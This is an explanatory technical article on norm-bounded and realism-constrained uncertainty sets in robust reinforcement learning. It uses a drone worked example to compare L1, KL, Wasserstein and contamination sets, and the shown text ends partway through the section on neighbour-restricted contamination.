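# Norm-bounded and realism-constrained uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning

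## What is an uncertainty set, and what does robust training do with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Robust reinforcement learning prepares the program for an environment that behaves differently from the one it learned in. Its central object is the uncertainty set, a collection of possible dynamics, or rules for how the environment moves from one situation to the next. Robust training looks for the decision rule that does best under the worst dynamics in the set.

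The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. For a walking robot, the state might hold the joint angles and velocities, the action the motor torques, and the transition probabilities the physics of the body and the floor. "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to fix the distribution of the next state. A policy $\pi$ assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states, and its quality is the expected discounted return:

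$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the average is over all sequences of events that $\pi$ and $P$ can produce together, each weighted by its probability.

If the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming finds the best policy. It computes the value $V(s)$ of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the values converge.

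In practice, designers don't know the true transition probabilities, so they work from a nominal model. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) describes this model as either a factory-set approximation or a simulator of the real system; in operations research it is more often an estimate from past records. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, lists corrupted data, noisy collection, missing assumptions and overlooked factors among the reasons such models are wrong. Optimisation makes the errors worse. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, point to the "optimizer's curse", in which the policy that looks best under a mistaken model tends to be one whose value the model overestimates, so on average it performs worse than predicted. In a sequential problem, the same model error affects every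 step.

### The robust objective

The robust approach replaces the single model $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ (many papers write "ambiguity set") and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy. If the set contains the true dynamics, a property called coverage, the policy's expected return in deployment will be at least this value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) interprets the formula as a zero-sum game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary, sometimes called "Nature", then picks the dynamics in the set that give that policy the lowest expected return. The adversary is usually a mathematical device and doesn't imply that the world is hostile.

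Worst-case training differs from domain randomisation, a common technique in robotics. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes domain randomisation as drawing environment parameters from broad distributions during training. The policy typically learns to do well on average over the draws, and a rare environment where it fails badly may have little influence on it. Under the robust objective, that one environment can determine the value that training optimises.

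A small example from Grand-Clément illustrates the objective. From a starting state, an agent moves to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which gives no reward, and then returns to the start. Action $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$, and action $a_2$ does so with probability $1-p$. The uncertainty set contains two models, $p=0$ and $p=1$. A policy that always takes $a_1$ always reaches the good state if $p=1$ but never does if $p=0$, so its robust value is zero. A policy that takes each action half the time reaches the good state on half its attempts under both models, and no other fixed mixture guarantees as much. An agent with memory can do better if the dynamics stay fixed, because its first attempt reveals which model is correct.

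### Norm-bounded sets and the robust Bellman equation

Most uncertainty sets in the literature are balls around the nominal model. Let $\bar p_{s,a}$ be the nominal distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. The construction that Russel calls the most common is

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\left\{p\in\Delta(\mathcal{S}) : \lVert p-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert\le \epsilon_{s,a}\right\},$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ stands for all probability distributions over the states and $\epsilon_{s,a}$ is the radius. This is a norm-bounded set. The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute differences between two distributions, the $L_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm takes the largest single difference.

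In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the nominal distribution over four next states is (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2). The distribution (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15) lies at an $L_1$ distance of 0.2 from it, and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) at a distance of 1.2, so a ball of radius 0.2 includes the first and excludes the second. The survey itself measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, $D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$, and a KL ball of radius 0.1 also includes the first and excludes the second. The KL divergence is not a norm (for one thing, it changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped), but authors often treat KL balls and norm balls as one family. A norm depends only on the probabilities, not on what the states represent, so a ball may allow a jump that no real machine could make.

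With a set of this kind for every state-action pair, the robust value of the best policy satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The ordinary Bellman equation is the same formula without the minimum. The minimisation, or "inner problem", is where the uncertainty set enters the training.

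If the four next states above are worth 0, 5, 10 and 20, rewards included, the nominal expectation is 9.5. An $L_1$ radius of 0.2 lets the adversary shift 0.1 of probability, because the distance counts each shift twice, once at the state that loses probability and once at the state that gains it. The most damaging shift is from the state worth 20 to the state worth 0, which lowers the expectation to 7.5. Suppose a second action leads with certainty, under the nominal model, to a fifth state worth 9. Ordinary training selects the first action because 9.5 is greater than 9. Robust training selects the second, because the same adversary can lower its value only to 8.1. Much of the caution in robust policies comes from comparisons like this, in which an action with widely spread outcomes loses more value than an action with even ones.

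Simple sets require little computation. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002 technical report; 2005 journal article) solves the $L_1$ inner problem with little more than a sort of the next states by value. It also proves that each pass of the robust Bellman equation reduces the distance between any two candidate value functions to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, so repeated passes converge to a single value function. On random problems with 500 states and ten actions, robust value iteration needed about as many passes as ordinary value iteration (roughly 150), and each pass took nearly twice as long.

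Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on random stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, using uncertainty sets drawn at a 95 per cent confidence level. The robust policy's return was about 15 per cent lower under the nominal model, but its worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. He called these experiments preliminary, and the problems were small and synthetic, but any robust method offers the same trade of lower nominal return for higher worst-case return.

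A robot with continuous states has too many states to list in a finite table of values, so neural networks approximate the values instead. A second learning system may act as the adversary, as in Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (2017). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that with a learned adversary the designer does not have to specify an uncertainty set, but the resulting policy has no formal certificate of robustness.

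### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation rests on an assumption about the shape of the whole set. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

The adversary may then choose the dynamics of each state-action pair independently. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$, so the dynamics of different actions in the same state may depend on one another. In the norm-bounded version, all actions in a state share one budget: $\sum_{a}\lVert p_{a}-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert\le\epsilon_{s}$.

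Ou and Bi explain the difference as one of timing. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the worst response to it, whereas under s-rectangularity it must commit before the agent acts. Grand-Clément's two-model example shows how much this can matter. The set is s-rectangular because a single $p$ governs both actions in the starting state. Enlarging the set to make it (s,a)-rectangular lets the adversary set $p=0$ for $a_1$ and $p=1$ for $a_2$. Both actions then lead to the bad state, and the guarantee drops from half the attempts to none.

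Dynamic programming needs an assumption such as rectangularity because it works backwards. It first computes the worst-case value from the next step onwards, then uses that value to find the worst case at the current step. These two minimisations can be done separately only if the adversary's choice at the current step doesn't restrict its later choices. Suppose one unknown parameter, such as friction or mass, governs the transitions out of two different states, and its worst value is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The backward recursion would use both values and arrive at dynamics that are not in the set. Without rectangularity, the robust problem is in general computationally hard, and the best policy may have to depend on the whole history.

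Iyengar's version of the assumption also lets the adversary choose again each time the agent returns to a state. He thought this was suitable for a traffic network, where conditions can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but less suitable for a data network, where a packet returns too quickly for that. He proved that the robust value of a stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is the same whether or not the adversary can choose again.

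### Where the sets came from, and what "realistic" can mean

Work on MDPs with imprecise transition probabilities goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973. According to Ou and Bi, most early papers constrained the probabilities with linear inequalities, which made the computation heavy and the policies very cautious. The modern form dates from Iyengar's article and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), which independently introduced similar formulations.

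Both works already tied the set to data. In a shorter conference version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui count the observed transitions and keep every transition matrix under which those counts are likely enough. They also describe sets based on relative entropy, sets that use prior information, and finite lists of scenarios. Iyengar builds confidence regions from relative entropy and approximates them with simpler shapes, including an $L_1$ ball. He advises against ordinary $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ balls, which were popular at the time, arguing that statistical theory offers no way to set their size.

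A ball and a realistic set are therefore not strict opposites. "Norm-bounded" describes a shape, and "realistic" describes the reason for letting a model in. An $L_1$ ball whose radius comes from a confidence level has a claim to both names. The word "realistic" itself covers at least three criteria:

- **Allowed by physics.** The set leaves out dynamics that break a known constraint. It may fix at zero the probability of every transition that cannot occur, or admit only models that some mass or friction coefficient within known limits would produce.
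- **Consistent with data.** The set contains the dynamics that past observations have not ruled out. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive from an observation history a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$.
- **Likely under a learned model.** A generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, supplies or scores the candidates. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, mention two precedents: Wong and Kolter learned sets of perturbations with variational autoencoders, and Sun and colleagues used diffusion models to produce realistic changes to the images that an agent sees.

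These criteria can disagree. A gust of wind stronger than any on record is physically possible but may lie far outside what a learned model would generate. A confidence region built from only a few observations will be wide and may well contain transitions that physics forbids. A generative model can assign high probability to an impossible event if nothing in its training data indicates that the event is impossible.

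### Perturbed dynamics and perturbed observations

Much of the work that goes by the name of robust reinforcement learning concerns a different kind of perturbation. Chen and colleagues study policies that receive a false reading of the state. In their setting, the state-adversarial MDP, an adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a nearby one, usually from a norm ball $\{\hat s : \lVert s-\hat s\rVert_p\le\epsilon\}$, and the policy acts on what it sees:

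$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Perturbing an observation leaves $P$ unchanged, because the true state still drives the transition. A miscalibrated joint sensor perturbs the observation, while a heavier payload changes $P$. A radius of 0.1 also means different things for the two kinds of ball. The ball around an observation contains states, so its radius is in the units of those states, such as metres or radians. The ball around a nominal model contains probability distributions, and its radius measures how much probability may move.

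## What does a norm-bounded set let in that could not happen?

A ball around a nominal model includes other dynamics based only on their distance from it. Authors nevertheless tend to describe such balls as sets of realistic alternatives. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, for example, describes its set as holding "all plausible distributions" over next states, then defines it by a distance and a radius. Closeness can fail to match plausibility in at least four ways, and a small example helps show how much this matters.

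Consider a drone in steady flight. One step later it will be in one of four states, with these values and nominal probabilities:

| Next state | Crash | Low | Level | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Nominal probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The nominal value is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose also that the drone is too high for any gust or motor fault to bring it to the ground within a single step, so the zero under "crash" is a physical fact.

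### Transitions to unreachable states

An $L_1$ ball of radius 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability from any state to any other. It therefore contains the distribution (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), in which the drone sinks twice as often as expected, perhaps because of a heavier payload. It also contains (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), in which one step in ten ends in a crash. Both are exactly 0.2 from the nominal distribution, so any radius that admits the first also admits the second.

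*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) objects that the sets earlier work used to learn robust policies from samples allow any state to follow any other in one step. An unexpected air current can push a drone in any direction, but only into neighbouring states. In the paper's other example, an agent walks across a grid to a goal past a cliff. A robust policy should allow for a fall on a square beside the edge, but it has no reason to on a square several steps away, where no single step leads over the edge. Under a contamination set, which mixes the nominal distribution with an arbitrary one, the Bellman update includes the risk of a fall at both squares.

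An $L_1$ ball does much the same. If the best next states have a combined nominal probability of at least $\epsilon/2$, the worst case over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is

$$\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')V(s')-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{worst}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{best}}$ is the highest value among the next states and $V_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest value anywhere in the state space. The deduction for the drone is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and it would be the same at two metres above the ground as at two hundred. A penalty that hardly varies with the real danger makes every state look worse and does little to steer the policy towards the safer ones.

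### Perturbations in impossible directions

Real errors often go in only one direction. A drone with a worn battery has less thrust than its simulator assumes, never more. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, observe that the usual norm balls cannot represent such one-sided errors because the balls are symmetric. If a ball contains a perturbation, it also contains every reordering or sign change of the entries that keeps their sum at zero. In their example, a large buy order pushes the price up, but the ball must also include the matching fall.

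The symmetry matters only when the impossible direction is harmful to the agent, because better outcomes don't change the worst case. Suppose the drone has just released a parcel and is lighter than the nominal model assumes. Any error makes it rise more often, as in (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and since "high" is worth as much as "level", the value stays at 9.8. The ball also contains the mirror image (0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), in which the lighter drone sinks more often and the value is 9.6. Excluding crashes from the ball would not remove this model, because the drone can reach the "low" state.

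Some versions of the norm set contain vectors that are not probability distributions. Ma and Huang define perturbations that sum to zero and add them to the nominal probabilities, which can make an entry negative. Like earlier work on norm sets, they assume the radius is small enough to prevent this. No positive radius is small enough for a ball around the drone's nominal distribution, because "crash" has nominal probability zero and half of the directions lower it. The assumption can hold for a ball only if the nominal model gives every state a positive probability, which few physical models do. The norm-bounded set defined earlier avoids this problem because it includes only members of $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$.

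### One radius for different units

An $L_1$ distance between distributions has no units, but other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, depend on a distance between states. The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, note that the distance between states typically comes from a Euclidean norm, and they use one common radius for the balls around all state-action pairs.

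*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone's state by three coordinates of position and three of velocity. A Euclidean norm over all six coordinates counts a position error of 0.1 metres as much as a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second. If a step lasts 0.02 seconds, the position error requires an unexplained speed of 5 metres per second. The velocity error requires an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half that of gravity, which a strong gust might supply. The set also depends on the choice of units. Recording position in centimetres while keeping velocity in metres per second makes position errors count a hundred times as much. Dividing each coordinate by the size of its typical error would remove this dependence, but it requires knowing the typical errors, which is already knowledge about which perturbations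 are plausible.

Although the KL divergence has no units, the same radius can allow very different changes in the quantity being modelled. Li and colleagues consider a warehouse where customer demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a single rate. A manager may well know how far the true rate could be from the recorded one, but Li and colleagues argue that it is unclear how to turn this knowledge into a KL radius, because the same difference in rates can give divergences that are orders of magnitude apart. Between Poisson distributions with rates $\lambda$ and $\lambda_0$, the divergence is $\lambda\log(\lambda/\lambda_0)-\lambda+\lambda_0$. A rise from 1 order a day to 2 gives 0.386, while a rise from 100 to 101 gives 0.005. A radius of 0.1 would allow a rise of about half an order a day from a rate of 1, and about four and a half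 from a rate of 100.

### Independent changes where real changes are linked

A single cause usually changes many transitions at once. Extra mass makes a drone respond more slowly to every command, and a busy season raises demand no matter how much the warehouse orders. An (s,a)-rectangular ball has a separate budget for each state-action pair, so the adversary can combine changes that no common cause would produce.

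The two-model example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* has already shown that this freedom can destroy a guarantee. In the warehouse, the adversary can choose high demand after a small order, which loses sales, and low demand after a large one, which leaves stock unsold. Real demand couldn't react to the order this way, because customers don't know what the warehouse has ordered.

An s-rectangular ball makes the actions in a state share one budget, which only partly fixes this problem. Li and colleagues object that the link between actions then depends on how the designer adds up the divergences and has no basis in the demand itself. The adversary has to divide its budget, but it can still use half to raise demand after small orders and half to lower it after large ones.

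Any rectangular set can have this fault, whatever its shape, because the fault comes more from rectangularity than from the norm. The independence also extends over time. In the sets of Hafsi and colleagues, the adversary chooses the dynamics of each step independently of the last, although a payload does not change weight between steps.

### Why the worst case falls on these models

A ball contains many realistic models too, but the robust Bellman equation uses only the minimum of $\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$ over the set. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum lies on the edge of the set, where the adversary has used its budget to move probability wherever each unit reduces the sum most. In the drone example, moving a unit from "level" to "low" reduces the sum by 2, while moving it from "level" to "crash" reduces it by 10. The adversary therefore gains nothing from moving probability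 to "low" while "crash" is available.

The worst states also tend to be the ones that cannot follow from normal operation, because engineers design machines so that disaster is many steps away from ordinary use. The nominal probability of these states is therefore often zero, but a minimisation based only on value will still select them.

For the drone, the worst-case value in the $L_1$ ball is 9.8 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.8. With "crash" excluded, the same budget can only make the drone sink more often, so the worst-case value is 9.8 − 0.1 × 2 = 9.6. Removing every realistic distribution from the ball would leave its robust value at 8.8.

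An unrealistic member of an uncertainty set does no harm if another member gives the minimum value. Ma and Huang consider a set that contains the true dynamics and some others. If the true dynamics are the worst in the set, the others change nothing. If one of the others is worse, the robust value drops below the policy's actual return, and the policy becomes more conservative. They concede that neither their own sets nor standard ones can rule out this second outcome, and argue only that a smaller set is less likely to contain such a member.

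A pessimistic value also does no harm until it changes a decision. Suppose the drone has a second action, "abort", that ends the flight at once with a fixed reward of 9.2 and leaves no next state for the adversary to perturb. The robust policy aborts under the ball, where flying on is worth 8.8, but flies on under the plausible set, where flying on is worth 9.6. Aborting is over-conservative here because it gives up 0.6 if the nominal model is right, and 0.4 even if the drone sinks twice as often. If the reward for aborting were 8.5, both policies would fly on, and if it were 9.7, both would abort.

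Reducing the radius does not solve the problem. Under an $L_1$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, flying on has a value of $9.8-5\epsilon$, which exceeds 9.2 only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.12. A ball that small allows less than 0.06 of probability to move, so it no longer contains the model in which the drone sinks twice as often. The designer therefore has to either include impossible crashes or exclude a perturbation that could well occur.

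The effect also compounds over a flight. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary can put 0.1 of probability on "crash" at each step. Over ten steps, the drone then crashes with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, about 65 per cent, even though it is flying too high to hit the ground in a single step.

### Do other distances do better?

Each distance has its own scale, so the comparison uses the smallest ball under each distance that lets the probability of "low" double from 0.1 to 0.2, the plausible perturbation that the designer wants to cover. For the $L_1$ norm, that ball has radius 0.2.

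**Total variation** is half the $L_1$ distance, so a radius of 0.1 gives the same ball and the same worst case of 8.8. It remains a common choice in theoretical work. For example, *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a total-variation set in its analysis. Part of the appeal is that the robust value can be computed efficiently. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) lists norm and contamination sets among those with this property.

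**The KL divergence** gives a different answer. The smallest KL ball that lets "low" double has a radius of

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx 0.0444,$$

where the second term treats "level" and "high" as one outcome, since they have the same value. The adversary cannot put any probability on "crash", because the term $p\log(p/0)$ is infinite for every positive $p$. The worst case is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, and the drone flies on.

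The form of the solution shows why. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a standard result that replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number $\lambda$:

$$\min_{p:\,D(p\Vert\bar p)\le\delta}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\delta\right\}$$

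When the maximising $\lambda$ is positive, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For the drone, $\lambda$ is about 2.47, so the factor for "low" is 2.25 times the factor for the other two states, which raises the probability of "low" to 0.2. The factor for "crash" would be much larger, but the nominal probability of "crash" is zero, so it stays zero.

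The right-hand side is an average over the nominal model alone, so a learner can estimate it from nominal samples, which helps explain why KL balls are so common in current work. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* places one around the dynamics of the training environment. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one for each state-action pair in continuous control. On five tasks under common perturbations, it earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of soft actor-critic, the non-robust algorithm it builds on. A KL ball can therefore be very useful even if it lets in dynamics that could not happen. But a comparison with a non-robust method doesn't show how a more realistic set would have performed.

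Whether a "KL ball" can include unreachable states depends on the order of the two distributions, so two papers that use the term may mean different sets. If the nominal comes first, as in $D(\bar p\,\Vert\,p)$, often called the Burg entropy, the divergence can be finite even when $p$ gives probability to a state that has none under $\bar p$. The smallest such ball that allows the probability of "low" to double has a radius of about 0.0367, and its worst case puts 3.4 per cent of the probability on "crash", for a value of 9.43.

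**Chi-squared sets** also differ in whether they allow "crash". The version $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\bar p(s'))^2/\bar p(s')$ excludes it because it divides by the nominal probability. With a radius of 0.111, this version gives 9.6, like the KL ball. A version that divides by $p(s')$ allows "crash".

**The Wasserstein distance** accounts for how far probability moves, but it does not solve the problem. Suppose the four states lie on a line, one unit apart, in the order crash, low, level, high. Moving 0.1 of probability from "level" to "low" gives a distance of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the radius is 0.1. That radius also allows all the probability of "low" to move to "crash", which lowers the value by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The worst case is then 9.0, and the drone aborts.

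Here "crash" is next to "low" on the line, and the distance treats neighbours as reachable. The drone's present position doesn't matter, because the effort is measured from where the nominal model puts the drone after the step. The adversary could also move 0.05 of the probability from "level" straight to "crash", two units away. The designer could increase the gap between "crash" and "low", but "crash" remains the most damaging target until the gap exceeds four units. To pick that number, the designer must already know that the crash is implausible. A more direct method is to list the states that may receive probability. The Wasserstein set in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) includes such a list, called a support set. If the list omits "crash", the drone's worst case rises to 9.6. The same paper notes that at a very large radius, the ball contains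 every distribution that puts all its probability on a single listed state, so only the list limits the adversary.

| Ball | Radius | Probability of "crash" in the worst case | Worst-case value | Choice, if aborting pays 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.8 | Abort |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.8 | Abort |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.0 | Abort |
| KL, nominal first | 0.0367 | 0.034 | 9.43 | Fly on |
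| KL, nominal second | 0.0444 | 0 | 9.6 | Fly on |
| Chi-squared, nominal in the denominator | 0.111 | 0 | 9.6 | Fly on |
| $L_1$ without "crash" | 0.2 | 0 | 9.6 | Fly on |

This ranking would not hold for every problem. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives nearly the opposite ranking. It compares the worst-case distributions from a Wasserstein ball and a Burg-entropy ball in numerical tests and concludes that the Wasserstein ones are likely to be more reasonable and realistic. It also criticises KL balls for leaving out too many relevant distributions. Which ranking holds depends on why the nominal model gives an outcome zero probability. If records show demand of 40 and 42 units but never 41, the zero at 41 is an accident of the records, and a distance that spreads probability to nearby values corrects it. The same spreading creates an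 error in the drone example, where the probability of "crash" is zero for physical reasons.

### Staying on the nominal support

The property that separates the KL ball from the $L_1$ ball is absolute continuity. A distribution $p$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal $\bar p$ if $p$ gives zero probability to everything that $\bar p$ does:

$$\bar p(s')=0\;\Rightarrow\;p(s')=0.$$

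With finitely many states, this means that the support of $p$ lies within the support of $\bar p$. Every $p$ in a KL ball defined by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar p) \le r$ has this property, for any finite radius $r$.

In distributionally robust optimisation, the wider field that studies worst cases over sets of distributions, a distance can "pop" a scenario if it allows positive probability where the nominal distribution has none, and "suppress" one if it allows zero probability where the nominal has some. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, reports that total variation can do both, while the KL divergence can only suppress. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a later survey, describes "restricted" sets, which prevent popping by keeping only the distributions in a divergence ball that are absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal. In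 robust planning, *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) applies this restriction to a total-variation ball, so states with zero nominal probability cannot receive any. For the drone, the restriction changes the result from 8.8 to 9.6.

Absolute continuity removes only the transitions that the nominal model excludes. It still allows the lighter drone that sinks more often and the demand that depends on the order, because both stay on the nominal support. A large radius creates a further problem. Wang and colleagues show that once a KL radius reaches $-\log p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability, the task becomes a "worst-path" problem. The adversary can then make any next state on the support certain, and the nominal probabilities no longer matter. For the drone this happens at a radius of about 2.3, where the ball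 contains a model in which the drone sinks every time, which is implausible even though it could plausibly sink once.

In continuous problems, the support may exclude almost nothing. In the drone model of Li and colleagues, the next velocity is the current one plus the effects of thrust, gravity and wind, plus Gaussian noise. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the support includes a jump to a thousand metres per second. A KL ball limits the probability of such a jump but cannot exclude it.

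The same model also shows how the support can exclude too much. Its next position is the current position plus velocity times the length of the step, with no noise. The nominal model therefore puts all its probability on one position, and dynamics that put the drone a millimetre away lie outside every KL ball. The extreme case is a simulator with no randomness at all, and engineers often simulate a robot arm this way, by solving its equations of motion. A KL ball of any radius around that simulator contains only the simulator itself. If the real arm has slightly more friction, its next state will differ slightly, and robust training with that ball will not have prepared the policy for it.

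Adding noise to the simulator lets the KL ball include shifted transitions, but the size of the shifts allowed by a given radius depends on the amount of noise. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the KL divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A shift of 0.1 metres per second gives a divergence of 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.1, and of 50 if $\sigma$ is 0.01. In both cases, the physical error is the same and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

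When the nominal model is estimated from data, it may give a possible transition zero probability because too few transitions were sampled. Wang and colleagues estimate each nominal probability as the share of $N$ sampled transitions that ended in a given state. A transition that occurs 5 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in twenty samples. If it does not appear, the KL ball around the estimate excludes the true dynamics at every radius, so enlarging the ball does not help.

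Whether to allow popping therefore depends on why the nominal probabilities are zero. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026), an applied study of ride-hailing under uncertain demand, recommends allowing it when expert opinion, surveys or domain knowledge suggest plausible scenarios that are missing from the data, and otherwise keeping to the scenarios in the data. A single drone can need popping allowed for some transitions and ruled out for others. A gust that happens to be missing from its flight log should be able to receive positive probability, but a one-step fall from cruising height should not. The $L_1$ ball admits both events and the KL ball excludes both, because the nominal model assigns each of them probability zero.

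## Can known limits on transitions trim the set?

Engineers often know something about a system's possible errors before they collect data on them. Hwang and Hong use knowledge about which states can follow which to cut implausible members from a common uncertainty set. Ma and Huang use knowledge about the direction of the error. Both methods are meant to keep the inner problem easy to solve.

### Contamination by any state

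The set that Hwang and Hong cut down is the $R$-contamination set. In 2021, Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, developed a robust form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action from sampled transitions. Their uncertainty set was

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\left\{(1-R)\,\bar p_{s,a}+R\,q \;:\; q\in\Delta(\mathcal{S})\right\}.$$

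Here $R$ is a number between 0 and 1, not the return. With probability $1-R$ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability $R$ it follows a distribution $q$ of the adversary's choice. The expected value is linear in $q$, so the adversary does the most damage by putting all of $q$ on the worst state:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=(1-R)\sum_{s'}\bar p_{s,a}(s')V(s')+R\min_{s'\in\mathcal{S}}V(s').$$

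For the drone in the previous section, with $R=0.1$, this gives 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.82. The $L_1$ ball of radius 0.2 gave almost the same value, 8.8. That ball contains the contamination set, because mixing in a tenth of another distribution changes the nominal one by at most 0.2 in $L_1$ distance.

The formula is very convenient for a learner. It needs samples from the nominal model and one further number, the lowest value in the whole table. But that number is the same in every state. If $m$ stands for the lowest robust value, the robust Bellman equation becomes

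$$V(s)=\max_{a}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma R\,m+\gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}\bar p_{s,a}(s')V(s')\right].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a constant added to every reward and a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-R)$, which is 0.891 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$. In a task that never ends, the constant changes the return of every policy equally, so the robust policy is the best policy under the nominal model with the smaller discount factor. In a task that ends at a goal, a negative $m$ acts as an extra penalty on each step, which encourages the agent to finish sooner. Neither effect gives the agent a reason to avoid a danger that has zero probability under the nominal model.

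### Contamination by neighbours only

Hwang and Hong define the neighbours of a state as the states that the nominal model can reach from it in one step under at least one action:

$$\mathcal{N}_s=\left\{s' : \bar p_{s,a}(s')>0 \text{ for some } a\in\mathcal{A}\right\}.$$

The adjacent $R$-contamination set is the ordinary one with $q$ restricted to distributions over $\mathcal{N}_s$. The adversary still puts all of $q$ on one state, but that state must now be a neighbour, so the last term of the inner problem changes from $R\min_{s'\in\mathcal{S}}V(s')$ to $R\min_{s'\in\mathcal{N}_s}V(s')$.

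For the drone, the worst neighbour is "low", worth 8, so the value rises from 8.82 under the ordinary set to 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.62 under the adjacent one. If aborting the flight is worth 9.2, the robust policy aborts under the ordinary set but flies on under the adjacent one. At $R=0.1$, the probability of "low" can rise only from 0.1 to 0.19. The designer wanted to let it double, which requires an $R$ of about 0.111. The value is then 9.6 under the adjacent set and 8.71 under the ordinary one.

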